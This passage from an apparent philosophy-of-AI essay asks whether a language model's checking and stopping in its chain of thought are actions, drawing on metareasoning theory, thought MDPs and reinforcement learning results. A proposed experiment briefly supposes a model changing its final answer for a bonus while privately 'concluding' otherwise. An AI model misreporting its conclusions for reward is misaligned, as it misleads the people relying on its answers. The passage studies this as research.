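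In *Epistemic Agency: Some Doubts* (2013), Setiya argues more generally that people believe things for reasons and that their beliefs change over time, but that they are not active in judging or inferring in any further sense. "Evaluative control" would then just be another name for believing things for reasons. Hieronymi calls it control because a belief follows the thinker's own assessment of what is true, and because others can ask her to defend it. Setiya could accept both points and still not call it agency. It isn't clear how much they disagree about beyond terminology. On either view, the offer of £1,000 gives the thinker no reason that could settle whether 119 is prime.

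In *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, Kearl models control over belief on practical agency. He treats certain beliefs as planning states that respond to reasons and that start and sustain mental behaviour. If he is right, we have reason to expect the same mechanism behind checking and concluding. That wouldn't show that the two respond to the same reasons, and Hieronymi's case depends on which reasons each responds to.

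### One reward for steering and concluding

A model trained like DeepSeek's R1-Zero looks like a counterexample. Each attempt gets a single score, so training raises or lowers the probabilities of the sentence that singles out 119 and the sentence that calls it composite together.

The reward can also favour a wrong answer. If the answer key mistakenly lists "eleven", the four attempts out of sixteen that end in "eleven" now get the positive scores, and training pushes the model towards that answer. The model then seems to reach the conclusion because it was rewarded for doing so.

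But training with rewards is more like the pill than the bribe. Training changes the numbers inside the model between attempts, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to consider the reward while it is working on a problem. Hieronymi allows that something other than evidence, such as a frightening threat, might cause a belief, but she says this wouldn't be believing at will. People also learn from rewards that don't distinguish steering from concluding. A teacher who marks only final answers shapes both a pupil's checking and her arithmetic, but the pupil still can't treat a good mark as grounds for thinking that 119 is prime. So a shared origin in reward doesn't settle the matter, which depends on what each step responds to once training is over.

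What counts as the model's conclusion also matters. A model could write "eleven" for many reasons besides having concluded it, just as a person offered £1,000 to say that 119 is prime could say so without believing it. If a model has anything like a belief about 119, it should affect how the model uses the number elsewhere, such as whether it factors 238 as 2 × 7 × 17.

An experiment could test the two sides separately:

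1. Stop the chain of thought when the list of eleven candidates is complete. Change how much a mistake would matter, and count how often the model checks 119.
2. Stop it later, with 7 × 17 = 119 already written out. Tell the model in some runs that the answer "eleven" earns a bonus, then see how it treats 119 in the rest of the problem and in new ones.
3. Keep the stakes fixed and change the evidence, for example by replacing 119 and its division with 127, which is prime, and the divisions that show it.

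The distinction holds if the stakes change how often the model checks, but its treatment of a number follows the evidence regardless of the bonus. It fails if the bonus leads the model to treat 119 as prime across later problems, even with the division in front of it. It also fails if the stakes make no difference to the checking, since the steering then wouldn't be responding to practical reasons. If the bonus changes only the final line and the model still factors 238 correctly, the model has misreported its conclusion, and the distinction still holds.

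The second step has to start from a fixed text, because otherwise a bonus might legitimately change the conclusion by prompting another check that finds something new. The evidence also has to be as conclusive as a division, because when evidence is weaker, the stakes may affect how much is enough. A slight tilt towards the bonus wouldn't prove much, since people drift towards convenient beliefs too. Hieronymi explains that a strong desire can cause a belief without being the thinker's reason for it.

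The experiments described so far don't settle this. Bogdan and colleagues changed the steering sentences but not the value of the answer. Irrelevant wording partly determines when distilled models verify, which suggests that steering may not be goal-directed, at least in models that learned by imitation.

Passing would show only that a model's checking and its conclusions respond to different considerations. It wouldn't settle whether the model could be committed to the truth of what it concludes. On Hieronymi's account, a believer has this commitment, and so is open to criticism if she can't defend what she believes. But Hieronymi allows that small children have beliefs without having the concept of belief, so a model wouldn't necessarily need to understand what believing is to have beliefs.

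## Choosing computations by their expected value

Whether to go back to 119 depends on how long a division takes and how much a wrong total would matter. The theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, measures both on a single scale. It treats each step of thinking as an action and ranks the steps by how much they are likely to improve the final decision.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two papers from 1968. Matheson showed that decision theory can be applied to the choice of calculations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Deciding whether to do a calculation is a bit like deciding whether to buy information, and Matheson drew on Ronald Howard's work on how much a person should pay for information before making a choice.

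Good is also known for a principle that Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes as lore: a rational person never turns down free information, since at worst it leaves her where she was. But thinking takes time and energy, and Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, counts knowing when to skip it as part of being rational. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that make the best choice of what to compute before they act.

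Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea of choosing computations by their expected value into a theory of rational metareasoning between 1988 and 1991. They modelled the possible results of each computation and used the model to control the search in a program that plays Othello.

### Thinking as a series of choices

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of computation. Given a thinker's beliefs, the value of a step is how much she can expect her final decision to improve if she takes that step and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all this thinking. Stopping has a value of zero, so she stops when no other step has a positive value.

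The words "continues in the best way" make this hard to calculate, because the value of each step depends on the steps that could follow it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the example of a decision tree, where the value of exploring one branch depends on whether the thinker will go on to explore others. Hay and colleagues therefore describe thinking as a Markov decision process, the same framework of states, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning uses. Theirs is a metalevel process, which means that it describes the thinking and not the world:

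- A state is the list of results that the thinker has obtained so far, which determines what she believes. (Later versions, such as the one in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), use the beliefs themselves as states.)
- An action is either a computation or the decision to stop, written ⊥.
- A computation leads to each possible new state with the probability that the thinker's current beliefs give to that result.
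- Each computation earns a reward of $-c$, its cost. Stopping earns the expected worth of whichever option looks best at that point.

The value of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is then

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations before stopping, $S_N$ is the state in which the thinker stops, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected worth of option $i$ given what she knows by then.

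Stopping was the hardest of the three kinds of steering to classify as an action, but here it is an action like the others, except that only stopping can produce a positive reward.

The fixed cost $c$ is a simplification. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a chess player in a tournament who thinks that moving her c-pawn is probably best. She could examine that move further, look at a bishop move, search for moves she hasn't noticed, or save her time for later in the game. The cost of a minute of thought is higher when she has little time left on her clock.

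### Two answers and a fallible check

A small example shows how much the later steps matter. A thinker has two candidate answers, A and B, which are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. She can run checks that each point to the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. The checks err independently of each other, so repeating the same division in the same way wouldn't count as a new check, because she might repeat the same slip. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and each check subtracts 0.05 from that value.

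She will be right 60% of the time if she answers immediately and 90% of the time if she runs one check and follows it. That is a gain of 0.30, or 0.25 after subtracting 0.05 for running the check.

The check supports A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which raises A's probability to 0.54 / 0.58, or 0.931. Otherwise it contradicts A, which raises the rival's probability to 0.36 / 0.42, or 0.857. The table shows the net value of running another check in each situation, first if she must stop afterwards and then if she can continue.

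| Results so far | Leading answer | One more check, then a forced stop | One more check, free to continue | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A, 0.600 | +0.250 | +0.271 | Check |
| One for A | A, 0.931 | −0.050 | −0.008 | Stop |
| One against A | Rival, 0.857 | −0.007 | +0.051 | Check |
| Two against A | Rival, 0.982 | −0.050 | −0.044 | Stop |

The disagreement is in the third row. After one result against A, the next check will probably favour the rival again and raise its probability to 0.982. But with probability 0.214 it will favour A, which returns her to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for the rival. If she has to stop after this check, her overall accuracy is 0.90. That is 0.043 better than answering now, which is less than the check's cost of 0.05.

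If she can continue, being sent back to 0.6 isn't so bad, because a further check is well worth its cost there. Write $v_0$ for the value of the starting position and $v_1$ for the value of the position after one result against A:

$$v_0 = -0.05 + 0.58 \times 0.931 + 0.42\,v_1$$

$$v_1 = -0.05 + 0.786 \times 0.982 + 0.214\,v_0$$

Solving these gives $v_0 = 0.871$ and $v_1 = 0.908$, and 0.908 is 0.051 more than the 0.857 she would get by stopping.

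So a thinker who values each check as if it were her last will run one check and stop, whatever it shows. This short-sighted rule is worth 0.85 on average. A thinker who plans ahead checks again after a result against A. She runs about 1.56 checks on average and is right about 95% of the time, and her policy is worth 0.871. The difference is small here. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the short-sighted rule calls for more thinking, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. This happens because it often takes more than one computation to change a person's mind.

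The planner also has no fixed limit on how many checks she might run, since every pair of conflicting results returns her to where she started. Hay and colleagues give a similar case and prove that the best policy still stops with probability one. They also show that its expected number of computations can't exceed the value of knowing the right answer for certain divided by the cost of a computation. In this example, the expected number is at most 0.4 / 0.05, or 8.

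The same reasoning applies to the models that Huang and colleagues criticise for continuing to reason after reaching the right answer. To show that a model continued for too long, we would need to know how confident it had reason to be in that answer and how much compute the extra tokens used.

### Deciding how to decide

The two-answer problem is easy to solve because one number summarizes all the results so far: the count for A minus the count against. Most problems can't be reduced like this. In the primes example, each of the eleven candidates might be unchecked, found prime or found composite, which makes 3¹¹ or 177,147 states of knowledge, even though the question is about a single total. The best policy has to specify what to do in every state that might come up, and the value of each choice depends on the choices after it.

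Working out the best policy is also a computation, so it takes time too. Someone who spends a minute deciding whether to do a ten-second division has wasted her time even if she decides correctly. She could first work out how much effort to put into that decision, but that takes effort too, and the same problem recurs at each further level. Sezener cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, choosing computations optimally is harder than solving the original problem. He concludes that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none at all, while a modest amount can do better than either.

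This regress resembles the one in Strawson's argument, where choosing a thought would require already having it. But the regress in metareasoning concerns the time and effort that calculation takes, and a thinker can end it by using a rule without first calculating whether to use it. The regress would threaten the idea that steering is an action only if every action had to come from a further calculation. Jenkins gave good reasons to deny that an exercise of control must itself be controlled, and the theory doesn't require further calculations either. A policy only has to match states with computations, and a thinker can follow a good policy without knowing why it is good.

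In practice, researchers look for rules that take little computation and come close to the best policy. The short-sighted rule is the simplest. Hay and colleagues also propose a "blinkered" rule, which considers one option at a time but allows any number of further computations about it. This rule would solve the two-answer problem exactly, because every check there concerns the same question. Callaway and colleagues point out that it is slower on large problems and doesn't apply directly to planning.

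Callaway and colleagues use two quantities that are easier to calculate, the improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking and the improvement from complete knowledge. The benefit of more thinking should lie between the two. After one result against A, a single check improves accuracy by 0.043, the best sequence of checks improves it by 0.118, and complete knowledge would improve it by 0.143, all before costs. They estimate the value of a computation as a weighted mix of such quantities and the cost, and they find the weights by trying many settings and keeping those that earn the most.

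They tested this on a problem similar to the two-answer one, in which a program could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. The program performed at most 5.19% worse than the best policy. It beat the short-sighted rule by between 6.78% and 35.8% when the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence. When gathering evidence carried a high penalty, the short-sighted estimate predicted the value of computation perfectly, presumably because a second step was unlikely to be worthwhile.

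Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extend the idea to actions that come before the thinking. In their example, a person chooses between a room with two boxes and a room with five, and may then keep the money from one box in that room. The amounts are random, so the rooms are equally good if she has to pick a box blindly, but she should choose the room with five if she can look inside the boxes before picking one. An action's value can therefore depend on how much she will be able to find out after taking it. Sezener and Dayan calculate this value once assuming no further thinking and once assuming unlimited thinking, and the true value lies between the two.

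Each of these methods ends the regress with a formula or a set of weights that the program doesn't reconsider while it runs. Learning can also supply such a rule. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a neural network that acquired human-like planning strategies through reinforcement learning, and a language model may learn when to check in a broadly similar way.

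### Whether people plan this way

In 2022, Callaway and a partly different team tested the theory on people. They analysed the results of 95 participants recruited online, who each played 25 rounds of a game in which they moved a cartoon spider through a web. A route consisted of three moves, and each position hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Players could click on a position to reveal its number, but then had to wait three seconds before clicking again. They could only click on positions next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. At any point they could stop clicking and move the spider.

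Each click stands for one step of planning, and the wait represents the time that step takes. The web has only 17 positions, but choosing which ones to reveal is a problem with over four billion possible states. The researchers could still calculate the best clicking strategy and compare it with what people did.

For the number of clicks they made, players earned on average 0.92 points less per round than they could have. They earned 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. They clicked on the most promising route 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 74.6% and 100% for the best strategy, depending on the cost of a click.

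The players' decisions about when to stop were less close to ideal. Like the best strategy, they were more likely to stop when the best route was well ahead of the next best, but the size of the lead affected them much less (the regression coefficients were 1.68 for the players and 4.64 for the best strategy). A model that valued each click as if it were the last predicted their behaviour poorly. The model of the best strategy predicted it well, but so did a much simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route. The best-strategy model fitted 45 players most closely, versions of the simple rule fitted 41, and other models fitted the remaining 9.

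This leaves open whether players were sensitive to the value of each click or just had a good rule for this game. A second experiment, with 298 other people, gives some evidence on this question. The researchers used a web with four separate paths and told players where the large gains and losses could be. When the large amounts were at the far ends of the paths, players tended to follow one path to its end before looking at another. When they were at the start, players compared the first positions of different paths. Both strategies were close to the best for their case, whereas players applying one fixed rule would have searched the same way in both cases.

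It is less clear what the experiments show about thinking, because a click is an outward act that reveals a fact, and the players never had to hold the web in memory. The researchers acknowledge that moving planning onto a screen may change it. But there is similar evidence from chess, where players think in their heads. Across more than 12 million online games, players spent longer on positions where further thought was more useful, and stronger players did this more.

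*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes a version of the clicking game designed to demonstrate that people gradually learn to adapt their planning to its costs and benefits. The game varies the price of a click and the range of the rewards. Gradual adaptation would fit the theory, but it would also fit a habit that feedback slowly changes. Someone who weighed the price afresh each time could click less as soon as she learned that it had gone up.

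### Where the worth of thinking comes from

In this theory, thinking has every part of a decision problem: states, actions, uncertain results, penalties and a policy that can be better or worse. But a computation is valuable only because it might change a choice, or as Sezener puts it, "only in a higher order way, through the alteration of actions." In the two-answer example, once a check has supported A, a single further check can't change the answer, because A would still lead by 0.6 to 0.4 even if that check contradicted it. The result would be informative, but worthless to her unless she might go on to check again.

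Hay and colleagues give an example in which a person has three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. She can find out exactly what the first option is worth, the second, or both, and each one she checks reduces her payoff by 0.2.

If the third option is worth 0, she should start by investigating the first. Learning about the second wouldn't change her choice by itself, because even at 0.25 it would look better than the alternatives. If the third option is worth 1, she should start with the second, because she would drop it if it turned out to be worth 0.25. So which option she should investigate first depends on the value of the third, even though the first two are the same in both cases and investigating them would tell her nothing about the third.

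This approach also distinguishes thinking about a bad option from choosing it. Some game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate using a method designed for choosing among slot machines, where every pull costs money. The method therefore steers away from moves that look poor. Hay and colleagues object that simulating a move usually takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad, so a program shouldn't avoid simulating a move just because playing it would be a mistake.

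Hieronymi's distinction between steering an inquiry and settling its question has a counterpart here too. Before the first check, A has a probability of 0.6. Afterwards it will be either 0.931 or 0.143, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.6. The thinker can therefore expect the check to make her right more often, but not to make her more confident of A in particular. If she could simply make herself confident, the formula would give the wrong values, because it calculates the reward for stopping from her own beliefs. Sezener's most general definition of a computation allows for something like this, since it includes deciding, like the fox in Aesop's fable, that grapes out of reach are sour.

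The theory also covers people who think about a question just because they want to know the answer, since the "decision" can be which answer to give. Icard notes that when the available actions are guesses about how things are, their value can be a measure of their accuracy. The theory therefore applies to someone counting primes out of curiosity, as long as a right total is worth something and checking takes time or effort.

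This leaves open whose goal it is. Icard describes a thin conception of rationality, on which an agent is rational if it acts and deliberates in the way that best leads to what is good for it. The standard of what is good needn't be the agent's own. For example, a psychologist can set the points in a game, and an engineer can choose what a machine should maximise. A thinker who checks exactly when the theory recommends it might therefore do so because she is trying to be right, or because training gave her a habit that happens to fit the problems she usually gets.

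## Chain-of-thought tokens as actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's check on 119 is an action by definition, because the policy selected it. How strongly this supports the view that language models act when they direct their reasoning depends on what the definition involves.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, formalize the standard description of text generation. After the model receives a prompt $x$ and writes the tokens $y_{<t}$, its state is $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ and its action is the next token, $a_t = y_t$. The reward is zero for every token except the one that ends the response, which receives $R(x, y)$, where $y$ is the whole response.

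Many reinforcement learning problems also have a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that language model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, which makes a right answer worth as much after five thousand tokens as after fifty.

### One action or thousands

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines two versions of the reinforcement learning process. In the token-level version, each token is an action. In the response-level version, the state is just the prompt, the entire response is a single action, and the process ends after one step.

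The choice makes no difference to the basic method of training, which changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$ fastest. If the whole response is one action, that direction is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09, and its logarithm, −2.41, is the sum of −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 (up to rounding). The formula therefore becomes

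$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

which is the gradient for the token-level version.

We could also group the terms of this sum in any other way without changing the gradient. If each sentence is one action, for example, "119 is worth checking" is an action and the commas are not. *ArCHer* (2024) proves a related result for conversations, that a policy has the same value whether the actions are whole utterances or single tokens.

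So the mathematics doesn't determine what counts as a single action. If it justified treating every comma as an action, it would equally justify treating the whole response as one action, with going back to 119 as part of it.

In some versions of training, it matters whether each token or the whole response is treated as the action. Developers often update a model using text from a slightly different version of it, and they correct for this by comparing the text's new and old probabilities. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole response has become about 21,000 times more likely, and ratios that large make training unstable. Correcting each token separately avoids the problem but optimises a slightly different quantity. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the per-token correction as a first-order approximation that works while the two versions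 are close.

The two formulations also differ in discounting. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) compared a token-level setup with $\gamma = 0.95$ to the one-action setup, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. The two did about equally well at producing text with the intended sentiment, but the one-action setup's text was less natural. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favours the token-level version because it allows rewards for individual tokens. These are good engineering reasons to prefer one unit, but they don't show where a model's actions begin and end.

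Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that the response-level description is the right one. They say the usual setup reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees some information, takes one action and receives a reward. Their reasons are that each state just records the tokens so far, nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, and the reward arrives only at the end. On their view, the whole response is the action, and writing the tokens only constructs it.

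I don't think this can show there are no smaller actions. A person walking through an empty maze also meets nothing unpredictable and gets her reward only at the exit. She still takes each turn, even though we could describe her whole route as a single choice.

### Adding thoughts to the decision process

Hanna and Corrado ask why a system trained on rewards would learn to think, since thinking itself produces no reward and doesn't change the environment. They study model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner doesn't use a model of its environment to plan ahead. Their thought Markov decision process (thought MDP) keeps the usual environment states and actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount. It adds a set $\mathcal{T}$ of thought states, a set $\mathcal{C}$ of thought actions, and a function $p_{\mathcal{T}}$ that determines which thought state each thought action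 leads to.

At each step, the policy uses the environment state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$ to select either an environment action or a thought action. Environment actions can change only $s$ and can earn a reward, while thought actions can change only $\tau$ and earn none. The value of a policy $\pi$, $v_\pi(s,\tau)$, is its expected total discounted reward starting from $s$ and $\tau$. The thought state need not be text. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes a similar design for classifying inputs, in which the thought state is a set of numbers that the network updates as it revises its guess.

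Hanna and Corrado assume that a thought action always has the same effect in the same state. They also assume that the agent can always reach some positive reward and that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might keep thinking to put off a penalty. In their model, a thought takes one time step, like any other action, and the environment does not change while the agent thinks. This last assumption is reasonable for writing an answer but not for driving a car. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies tasks in which the environment changes at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has finished thinking.

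In a language model, thoughts and answers are made of the same tokens, so Hanna and Corrado separate them by whether they affect the response's grade. Tokens that do are environment actions, and the rest are thought actions. For DeepSeek-R1, the program that checks the answer ignores the text between the thinking markers, so the tokens in that text are thought actions.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

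Hanna and Corrado's Proposition 4 says that an optimal policy for a thought MDP never takes a thought action. Suppose an optimal policy took $k$ thought actions in state $s$, moving from thought state $\tau$ to $\tilde{\tau}$, before it took an environment action. Then

$$v_{\pi}(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v_{\pi}(s,\tilde{\tau})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that has three thoughts before acting would get only 73% of the value it could have had by acting immediately. A policy that did the same thing without thinking first would be better, so this one isn't optimal.

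The proof requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, then $\gamma^k$ is also 1, and a policy that thinks first can be just as good as one that doesn't. Most language model training uses no discount, so the proposition doesn't directly apply to it.

It also requires that the policy can be any function. Such a policy could be a huge table with an entry for every pair of states, and improving it would just mean copying the entry for $\tilde{\tau}$ into the space for $\tau$. A language model instead computes each token by running the text through the same fixed number of layers.

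One of Hanna and Corrado's test questions is the sum 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. The optimal policy writes 26868 immediately after the equals sign. But a model writes the leftmost digits first, and these depend on carries from the digits to their right, so it would have to do nearly all the adding before it wrote anything. If the network can't do that much in one pass, no setting of $\theta$ gives the policy that the proof relies on. Writing down 8599, the sum of the first two numbers, gives the next pass a result to work from. The best policy that this network can carry out may therefore include thinking, even though the best possible policy doesn't.

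Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy in a finite set has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies that accurate, the shortest successful responses. When $\gamma$ is lower, a hasty, less accurate policy can be optimal. In a version of their example with my numbers, a careful policy always succeeds, and its reward is discounted by $\gamma^2$ or $\gamma^3$ with equal probability. A hasty policy succeeds 80% of the time, and its reward is discounted by only $\gamma$. The careful policy is better at $\gamma = 0.9$ (0.77 against 0.72), but the hasty one is better at $\gamma = 0.8$ (0.64 against 0.58).

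Ayoub and colleagues then trained models with a discounted reward for correctness, which shrank with each token of reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, the average response from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct fell from 218 to 170 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Responses from Llama 3 8B-Instruct fell from 125 to 109 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at about 81%. Accuracy held steady partly because they only considered discounts that hadn't reduced it in training.

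Their experiment with a smaller model is more informative. As they made the discount stronger, the model's responses became shorter, but eventually its accuracy fell. If a policy could be any function, it could skip the reasoning without losing accuracy. The drop in accuracy is what we would expect if the network needs some of its reasoning, although training may just have failed to find a way to do without it.

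### When training selects a thought

Proposition 4 describes where learning would end up under ideal conditions, while Theorem 5 covers what happens along the way when learning proceeds by policy iteration. This method alternates between calculating the values of the current policy and switching, in each state, to the action that looks best according to those values.

Suppose the current policy takes an environment action in $(s,\tau)$. Switching to a thought action that leads to $\tau'$ is worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$, because the agent waits one step and then follows its old policy from the new thought state. The method makes this switch only if that beats every environment action, including the current one, which is worth $v_\pi(s,\tau)$. So it requires

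$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, $v_\pi(s,\tau')$ must be greater than $v_\pi(s,\tau)$, so the method selects a thought only if it leads to a thought state from which the existing policy already does better. Hanna and Corrado describe thinking as a way of choosing between sub-policies that the agent already has.

They illustrate this with an agent in a row of ten positions that gets a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. Under its initial policy, it always walks away from the goal in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, the agent has learned to switch to the good thought state and then walk right. After four rounds, it walks right without switching first if it is already near the goal. After ten, it never switches, because it has learned to reach the goal without thinking first.

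By the same comparison, the model should stop thinking unless another thought would multiply the expected reward by more than $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thought that starts from a 50% chance of success has to raise it above 55.6%. This is similar to the value of computation, except that each thought reduces the expected reward by a fraction instead of a fixed amount. The value of a thought state also includes whatever the current policy does next. Writing "119 is worth checking" can therefore be worthwhile even though it removes nothing from the list, as long as the model tends to do the division next.

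Policy iteration considers every action in every state, whereas a language model learns only from what it happens to try. Hanna and Corrado have a result for this case too (Proposition 7). Suppose an agent succeeds with probability at least $p_0$ without a certain thought and at least $p_1$ after it, and it has the thought with probability at least $p_c$. They show that the thought lowers a standard bound on how hard the problem is to learn if

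$$p_c \, p_1 > p_0$$

So it isn't enough for a thought to be useful. The agent also has to have it often enough before training starts.

### Sums and a grid

To test whether language models meet the condition in Theorem 5, Hanna and Corrado gave eleven of them sums of five four-digit numbers. They used 1,000 questions with just the sum and 1,000 with worked steps added. For the sum above, the added steps replaced the first two numbers with 8599, then the first three with 13536 and the first four with 20018, leaving the model to add 20018 and 6850.

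The worked steps raised accuracy in all eleven models. Accuracy rose from 7.2% to 71.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.9% to 95.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. Even for Tulu-2-7b, which did worst with the worked steps, it rose from 0.3% to 28.5%.

These results show that the models do better from a good thought state, which is what the theorem requires. But none of the models chose to think, because the experimenters supplied the intermediate sums, all of them correct, and left only one addition to do. They also didn't then train the models with rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that training would have selected these steps.

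A discount would limit how much thinking these gains can justify. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $k$ steps of thinking are worth it for Qwen2.5-1.5B only if

$$0.9^k \times 0.712 > 0.072$$

which holds for $k$ up to 21. The worked steps in the example consist of 18 numbers and signs, or 47 characters without the spaces. If each number or sign is one action, the thinking is worthwhile (0.107 against 0.072). If each character is one action, it isn't (0.005 against 0.072). So with a discount per action, the choice of unit can decide whether the same piece of thinking pays.

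Hanna and Corrado's other experiment involved learning but no language. An agent in a five-by-five grid could either move or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate another agent that output A and headed for the lower right corner, or output B and headed for the upper left, switching between the two at random. Then they gave it a new task, rewarding it for reaching the lower right corner and then the upper left.

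The agent learned this much faster than one that couldn't output letters. Agents without the initial imitation training never learned it, with or without letters. A trained agent would output A and go to the lower right corner, then output B and go to the upper left.

At the start of training with rewards, thought actions made up about 30% of the agent's steps. The share then fell and settled at about 15%, roughly equivalent to two letters per episode.

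The agent that couldn't output letters eventually started to learn the task. Moving down two or three times in a row made it likely to continue to the lower right corner, so ordinary movements could partly replace the letter A.

### Does calling it an action make it one?

The argument from the formalism is that whatever a policy selects is an action, and a language model's policy selects the tokens in its chain of thought, so those tokens are actions. This is valid if "action" has the reinforcement learning sense throughout, but it leaves open whether the conclusion has any bearing on action in the sense that philosophers care about.

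Fitting reinforcement learning's definition of an action doesn't show that a system is pursuing a goal. A base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training with rewards, also assigns a probability to each possible next token. We can call those probabilities a policy and the tokens actions without changing anything about the model. We could do the same for a music player on shuffle, with the songs as its actions.

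The base model may also write many of the same sentences. The agent in the grid already output letters on about 30% of its steps before it got any rewards, only because it had imitated an agent that did. Samineni and colleagues suspect that reward training mostly refines abilities that language models already have. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes this question as actively debated.

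Another reason for doubt is that Hanna and Corrado's distinction between thoughts and other actions in language models depends on the grader. If the developer of the primes model started deducting points for untidy reasoning, the sentence about 119 would become an environment action, although neither the sentence nor the model had changed. DeepSeek's grader for R1-Zero also checked that the reasoning was between the right markers. Applied strictly, the definition makes the marker that ends the thinking an environment action, while the check on 119 is a thought action.

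The training Ayoub and colleagues used shows the same problem, because two descriptions fit it. We could say that the models' thoughts bring no reward and only delay it, or that every token of reasoning affects the grade and so isn't a thought.

A model's output can also affect the world without directly affecting the grade. Suppose a model sends 119 to a primality checker on a server, but the grade depends only on the final answer. The command counts as a thought under the rule for language models because it doesn't affect the grade directly, but not under the general definition, which requires thoughts to leave the environment unchanged. Ayoub and colleagues count tool use as reasoning when they decide which tokens to discount. The rule works for a model that only writes text, but it can't be what makes something a thought.

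A better argument for treating chain-of-thought tokens as goal-directed actions relies on how training makes them likely, rather than on researchers calling them actions. Training with rewards makes a model check its work more often because checking leads to right answers. The check therefore occurs partly because of the results that checking had in training, unlike a song on a shuffled playlist, which is picked at random.

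The basic method favours the steps that matter, such as the check, only on average over many attempts, because every token in a single attempt gets the same score. Han and Hu explain that the gradient, which is this kind of average, stays the same if we multiply each token's term in the sum by that token's advantage instead of by the reward. A token's advantage is how much better the model can expect to do after that token than just before it. Suppose that once the list of eleven is complete, the model checks 119 in 30% of attempts and is then right 90% of the time, but is always wrong if it doesn't check. Its average before choosing is 0.27, so checking has an advantage of +0.63 and not checking has one of −0.27. If it makes no difference whether the model then writes "so" or "thus", both of those have an advantage of zero.

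The methods developers use can depart from this. The version of DeepSeek's method that Samineni and colleagues analyse divides each attempt's score by its length, so a score of −1.73 comes to about −0.009 per token in a wrong attempt of 200 tokens, but only −0.0009 in one of 2,000. The method therefore discourages each token less when a wrong answer is long. When they trained a small model on number puzzles, its wrong answers eventually became much longer, while its right answers became only slightly longer. Some of the extra length in chains of thought may therefore come from dividing the score by length rather than from the usefulness of thinking, though that wouldn't explain why accuracy goes up.

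Samineni and colleagues also compared this method with a simpler one that makes the model's correct attempts more likely and its wrong ones less likely, with equal weight. On grade-school maths, Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% with DeepSeek's method and 91.5% with the simpler one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a larger gap on the number puzzles, scoring 71.4% and 65.9%. They conclude that the usual training is close to filtered imitation. But the filter keeps attempts because they end in the right answer, so it also selects them by their results. If they are right, that may be a reason not to call the method reinforcement learning, but checks could still become common because of what they lead to.

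The agent in the grid was already outputting letters before it got any rewards, but rewards taught it to output A at the start and B at the first corner, where they helped. This selection is a better reason to think of the letters as directed at a goal than the fact that Hanna and Corrado call them actions. Still, it explains only why the agent came to output them. The training procedure makes the comparison of values in Theorem 5 when it updates the policy, and the trained agent doesn't have to repeat it. The agent might go on outputting A at the start even if reaching the lower right corner no longer earned it a reward.

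## Goal or habit in a model's checking and stopping

If the agent in the grid kept outputting A after the lower right corner stopped giving a reward, it would be acting out of habit. Psychologists have a standard test for such habits in animals.

### Spoiling the reward

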